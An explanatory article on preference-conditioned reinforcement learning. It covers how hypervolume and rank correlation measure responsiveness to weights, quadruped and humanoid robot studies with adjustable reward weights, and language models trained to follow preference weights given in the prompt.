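Training encourages the policy to use the weights but doesn't guarantee that it will use them everywhere, and the usual measures of success can miss cases where it doesn't. The most common measure is hypervolume, the size of the region of possible scores that a set of behaviours covers. If scores run from 0 to 1, a gait that scores 0.9 on speed and 0.3 on quietness covers every pair of scores that it equals or beats, a rectangle with an area of 0.27. A gait with the scores reversed covers another 0.27. The rectangles overlap by 0.09,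 so a policy that can produce both gaits has a hypervolume of 0.45.

But a policy that ignores the slider and always scores 0.7 on both objectives has a higher hypervolume, 0.49, even though the owner can't change its behavior.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues found the same problem in three video games. In a battle-arena game, an ordinary agent with no preference input had a hypervolume of 1.33, compared with 0.37 for a preference-conditioned agent. The ordinary agent also scored higher in Snake, and the conditioned agent scored higher only in Tetris. Expected utility, another common measure, didn't reliably rank the conditioned agent higher either. One reason is that it scores each preference using the best behaviour in the whole set, even if the agent produced that behaviour for a different preference.

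De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose measuring the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return. It is 1 if the return always rises with the weight, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if the return always falls. In Tetris, the three correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87. In Snake, the correlation was 0.96 for one objective but −0.66 for another, so raising the second objective's weight tended to lower its return. An average over all the objectives would have hidden this reversal. They suspect that a badly designed reward caused it.

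### Three settings for a four-legged robot

The reward for a walking robot has around ten terms, and an owner would struggle with ten sliders. Mousa and colleagues therefore offer the operator of their Go2 only three settings: tracking (how closely the robot follows commands), stability and efficiency. The other terms stay fixed:

reward = w₁ × tracking + w₂ × stability + w₃ × efficiency + fixed terms

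The fixed terms encourage proper steps, equal use of all four feet, and a normal posture. During training, each of the three weights is at least 0.1, because a robot whose tracking weight is zero may have no incentive to learn to walk.

To test this design, the team trained versions that treated the fixed terms differently:

| Gait-shaping terms | Falls | Rank correlation | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
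| Fixed | 6.0% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Removed | 13.1% | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Mixed into the three objectives | 16.5% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Offered as a fourth setting | 21.8% | 0.45 | 0.51 |

Removing the reward terms that maintain a sound gait gave the highest hypervolume, but the robot fell twice as often and could no longer walk usably when efficiency got most of the weight. Offering those terms as a fourth setting was even worse, because an operator could then turn them down.

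When the finished policy was tested under 100 preferences, 67 of its behaviours were undominated. The rank correlation averaged 0.843, with 0.93 for efficiency, 0.83 for stability and 0.77 for tracking. Even a very responsive policy would probably score below 1, because two preferences can give tracking the same weight but divide the rest differently between stability and efficiency, which also affects how well the robot follows commands. The robot fell in 7.5% of these simulated walks, mostly at extreme settings.

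The single policy did about as well as separate policies for each objective. It scored higher than they did on tracking and efficiency and somewhat lower on stability.

The team also gave the policy a small bonus for acting differently under different preferences. When they made this bonus ten times stronger than in the final version, hypervolume reached 0.85, the highest in that comparison, but the rank correlation fell to 0.48, compared with 0.80 without any bonus. The stronger bonus made the robot's behaviour more varied, but the variation matched the operator's requests less closely.

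They then ran the policy on a real Go2 without further training. The table compares a weight of 0.8 on one objective with equal weights on all three, averaged over five trials:

| Commands | Energy per metre, efficiency at 0.8 | Position error, tracking at 0.8 | Velocity error, tracking at 0.8 | Peak tilt, stability at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same recording every time | −17.9% | −24.2% | +11% | −19.4% |
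| Fast, by joystick | −30.4% | −25.5% | +72% | −59.0% |
| Slow, by joystick | −11.3% | −38.7% | +32% | −8.7% |

Changing the preference cut energy use by up to 30.4% and position error by up to 38.7%. The largest changes came from runs where a person steered by joystick, so the commands differed between preferences. Runs with recorded commands give a fairer comparison, and the improvements in those were between 18% and 24%.

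The result for tracking is mixed. The tracking reward measures velocity, not position, but the robot's velocity error rose in all three conditions when tracking got more weight. Mousa and colleagues explain that the robot reacts more aggressively to each command, which reduces drift over the whole route. That may be true, but raising this setting would not help an operator who wanted the robot to hold its speed. On the recorded commands, the robot also used 36% more energy per metre when tracking got more weight.

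Some requirements shouldn't be adjustable. For example, an owner who wants a humanoid robot to save battery presumably still wants it to get up after a fall. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PCHC*, trained a humanoid to get up with one adjustable weight for saving energy and one for withstanding disturbances. A motion prior and other fixed rewards keep its movements natural and stable. With all the weight on withstanding disturbances, the robot used 666 joules on average and recovered 97% of the time. With all the weight on saving energy, it used 463 joules but recovered only 62% of the time.

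With equal weights, the same policy used less energy than an earlier fixed controller and recovered more often (76% compared with 69%), so letting the preference vary didn't make performance worse at this setting.

### Five styles and four places to combine them

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, get closer to the way a robot moves. Their simulated humanoid has a fixed reward for keeping a given direction and speed, and five adjustable styles: energy saving, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. They ask at what point in training the system should combine the rewards. They compare four options, listed from earliest to latest:

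- Reward: the system adds up the weighted rewards at each step, and one critic predicts the total.
- Advantage: each objective has its own critic. The system works out how much better or worse than expected an action was on each objective, and adds up these differences, known as advantages.
- Loss: the system keeps the advantages separate for longer. The learning algorithm limits how far one update can change the policy, and here it applies that limit to each objective before adding up the results.
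- Gradient: each objective proposes its own change to the network. If two proposals conflict, a method called PCGrad removes the conflicting part of each before adding them.

To test a style, they raise its weight from 0.05 to 0.95 in 15 settings while the other four styles share the rest equally. Three invented styles and four settings are enough to show how their measures work. Here the weight on arm swing rises:

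| Weight on arm swing | Arm swing | Foot clearance | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Response is the average slope of the style's own score. Arm swing rises by 0.30 while its weight rises by 0.6, so the response is 0.5. Leakage is the average slope of the other scores, ignoring their signs. Foot clearance has a slope of 0.1 and energy saving a slope of −0.4, so the leakage is 0.25. Selectivity is response divided by leakage, which gives 2. (Huang and colleagues average response and leakage over all the styles before dividing.)

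Because the settings are evenly spaced, the slopes depend only on the first and last rows. Rank accuracy uses every row. It is the share of pairs of settings in which the higher weight led to the higher score. Only one of the six pairs in the table, 0.4 and 0.6, is in the wrong order, so rank accuracy is 5/6, or 83%.

A policy that follows its input should show some leakage, because raising one weight lowers the others, and their scores should fall too. With five styles, if every score equalled its weight, the response would be 1, the leakage 0.25 and the selectivity 4.

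Huang and colleagues trained each version three times in a simulator called ProtoMotions. They then repeated the comparison, without the gradient version, in another called MimicKit:

| Simulator | Combined at | Hypervolume | Response | Leakage | Selectivity | Rank accuracy | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions | Reward | 0.316 | 0.454 | 0.285 | 1.61 | 85% | 0.76 |
| ProtoMotions | Advantage | 0.109 | 0.232 | 0.108 | 2.16 | 81% | 0.41 |
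| ProtoMotions | Loss | 0.103 | 0.225 | 0.112 | 2.04 | 79% | 0.41 |
| ProtoMotions | Gradient | 0.104 | 0.233 | 0.114 | 2.07 | 80% | 0.39 |
| MimicKit | Reward | 0.238 | 0.510 | 0.402 | 1.27 | 92% | 0.87 |
| MimicKit | Advantage | 0.298 | 0.485 | 0.350 | 1.39 | 94% | 0.87 |
| MimicKit | Loss | 0.290 | 0.500 | 0.352 | 1.42 | 94% | 0.86 |

In ProtoMotions, combining the rewards early gave the owner a much wider range of behaviour, with a hypervolume of 0.316 compared with 0.109 for combining advantages. Combining advantages gave more precise control, with a selectivity of 2.16 compared with 1.61. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding up the rewards first means nothing later in training can keep the objectives separate.

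Selectivity is a ratio, so a policy can score well while hardly changing anything, which makes the precision less useful than it looks. With combined advantages, the response for smoothness was 0.009 and its rank accuracy was 53%, about chance, so an owner who turned up smoothness would notice no effect. The policy was also much worse at walking in the right direction at the right speed. With combined rewards, turning up energy saving changed the other styles more, on average, than it changed energy use.

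Part of the ranking reversed in the second simulator, MimicKit. The later methods had the higher hypervolume there, and all three versions did about equally well at the task. The later methods still leaked less, but by a smaller margin. The simulators differ in the robot, the recorded motions and the details of training, so the study can't show which of these changed the ranking. An engineer has to measure which choice works best on a new robot.

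### Language models that read the preference

With a language model, the preference weights can go in the prompt. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's question and train the model on the rewards weighted in those proportions. In one example, the user asks which animals a person can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists animals. With equal weights, it also tells the user to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declines to answer.

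Developers have to decide how often each weighting should come up in training. Lee and colleagues found that drawing mostly balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, the same choice left the model with hardly any range, and drawing more extreme weights restored it. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore adjusts the mixture during training:

maximise over θ the minimum over p of: average over w drawn from p of [ w · v(θ, w) ]

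Here p is the distribution from which the system draws the weights. An adversary keeps shifting p towards the preferences that the current model scores worst on, so the model trains more on those. A low score doesn't always mean that more training would help, though, since some preferences may be hard for any model to satisfy.

Training took 8.95 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 102 hours to train separate models for 11 weightings, and the results were as good or better. Changing only the opening sentence also let the model follow a pair of objectives it hadn't trained on. Its answers then covered four to five times the range of the untrained model's answers to the same sentences. That untrained model, LLaMA-2-7B, is small and old, and current models probably respond better to these sentences without special training.

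He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, also put the preference in the prompt, but they want the scores themselves to match it. Besides the weighted sum of rewards, their training includes a penalty:

max(0, mean squared difference between rewards and preference − φ)

where φ is the difference they tolerate. This makes the preference partly a target and, as with attribute strengths, an answer can miss the target by being better in every respect. If a user asks for 0.5 on two objectives and an answer scores 0.9 on both, the mean squared difference is 0.16.

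He and colleagues justify the penalty with a small test problem in which an agent can fish or gather wood. When trained on weighted sums alone, the agent mostly did one activity, much as weights on speed and quietness can fail to select a middle gait. With the penalty, the agent divided its effort roughly as requested.

### A few models to choose from

A company may prefer to keep a handful of models, each with fixed weights, because it can test each one before release. The three gaits from the section on demonstrations show how few may be enough. Brisk scores 10 on speed and 2 on quietness, creeping scores 2 and 10, and middle scores 7 on both. If the company keeps only the middle gait, an owner who cares only about speed gets 7 instead of 10, a loss of 30%. If it keeps brisk and creeping instead, no owner loses more than about 14%. The worst case is an owner with equal weights, who gets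 6 instead of 7.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, do this for language models with a method called PALM. PALM starts with a grid of possible weights but trains a model only where it can't prove that an existing one is good enough. The proof often uses the fact that the best score at a weighting between two others can't exceed the corresponding weighted average of their best scores. With the three gaits, the best score is 10 at a weight of 1 on speed and 7 at a weight of 0.5, so at 0.75, halfway between them, it can't be above 8.5. The brisk gait scores 8 there, which is within 6% of that limit, so there is no need to train another gait. At the end, PALM drops any model that the others make unnecessary.

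In one experiment with four objectives and a grid of 14,911 weightings, PALM trained 11 or 12 models and kept five. The largest set for each of the four tasks had between three and six models. These sets usually came closer to the best score for every weighting than sets of the same size with evenly spaced or random weights, although PALM had trained more models to find them.

In a small set of models, evenly spaced weights can make one model nearly redundant. When the researchers asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the model with equal weights gave almost the same answer as one of the extremes. The model with the weights PALM chose, about 0.7 and 0.3, gave an answer that differed from both extremes.

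Kim and colleagues suggest offering such a set as presets to users who can't state weights. In their example, a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness asks for weights of 0.75 and 0.25, but gets a model that doesn't behave as they intended. With presets, the user can instead read a few sample answers and pick the preset they prefer. But PALM's guarantee covers only weighted sums of the rewards the developers supplied, so a user who wants something those rewards don't measure may find none of the presets suitable.

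### When the right setting is still wrong

A robot can follow its settings exactly and still not walk the way its owner wants. *One Policy, Many Styles* scores arm swing by how fast the shoulders rotate, up to 3 radians per second. If rank accuracy for this style were 100%, more weight would always produce faster rotation. An owner who raised the weight hoping for a relaxed swing might get a robot that pumps its arms.

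Huang and colleagues wrote all five style scores by hand, so these are explicit objectives even though their names sound like matters of taste. Each score also has a built-in direction. For example, the score for step width rises as the feet move apart, up to 40 centimetres, and a weight can't be negative. An owner who likes the narrow steps of a runway walk can set the weight to zero, but then the other objectives determine step width.

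Neither Huang and colleagues nor Mousa and colleagues asked people to choose a setting and live with the result. Their measurements show that the controls work, but not that any setting gives an owner the walk they would choose.

An engineer could also add a slider for a learned score, such as one for naturalness. The policy would probably exploit that score's errors most at the slider's highest setting, so the owner would have to check the extreme settings closely as well as their everyday one.

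An engineer can check whether an owner has a preference among the available settings by hiding the numbers, starting the slider at a different position each evening and letting the owner adjust it until the walk seems right. If the owner keeps stopping near the same place, the setting probably reflects a stable preference. If the final position depends on where the slider started, the owner may not care about that objective, or may want a walk that the slider can't produce.
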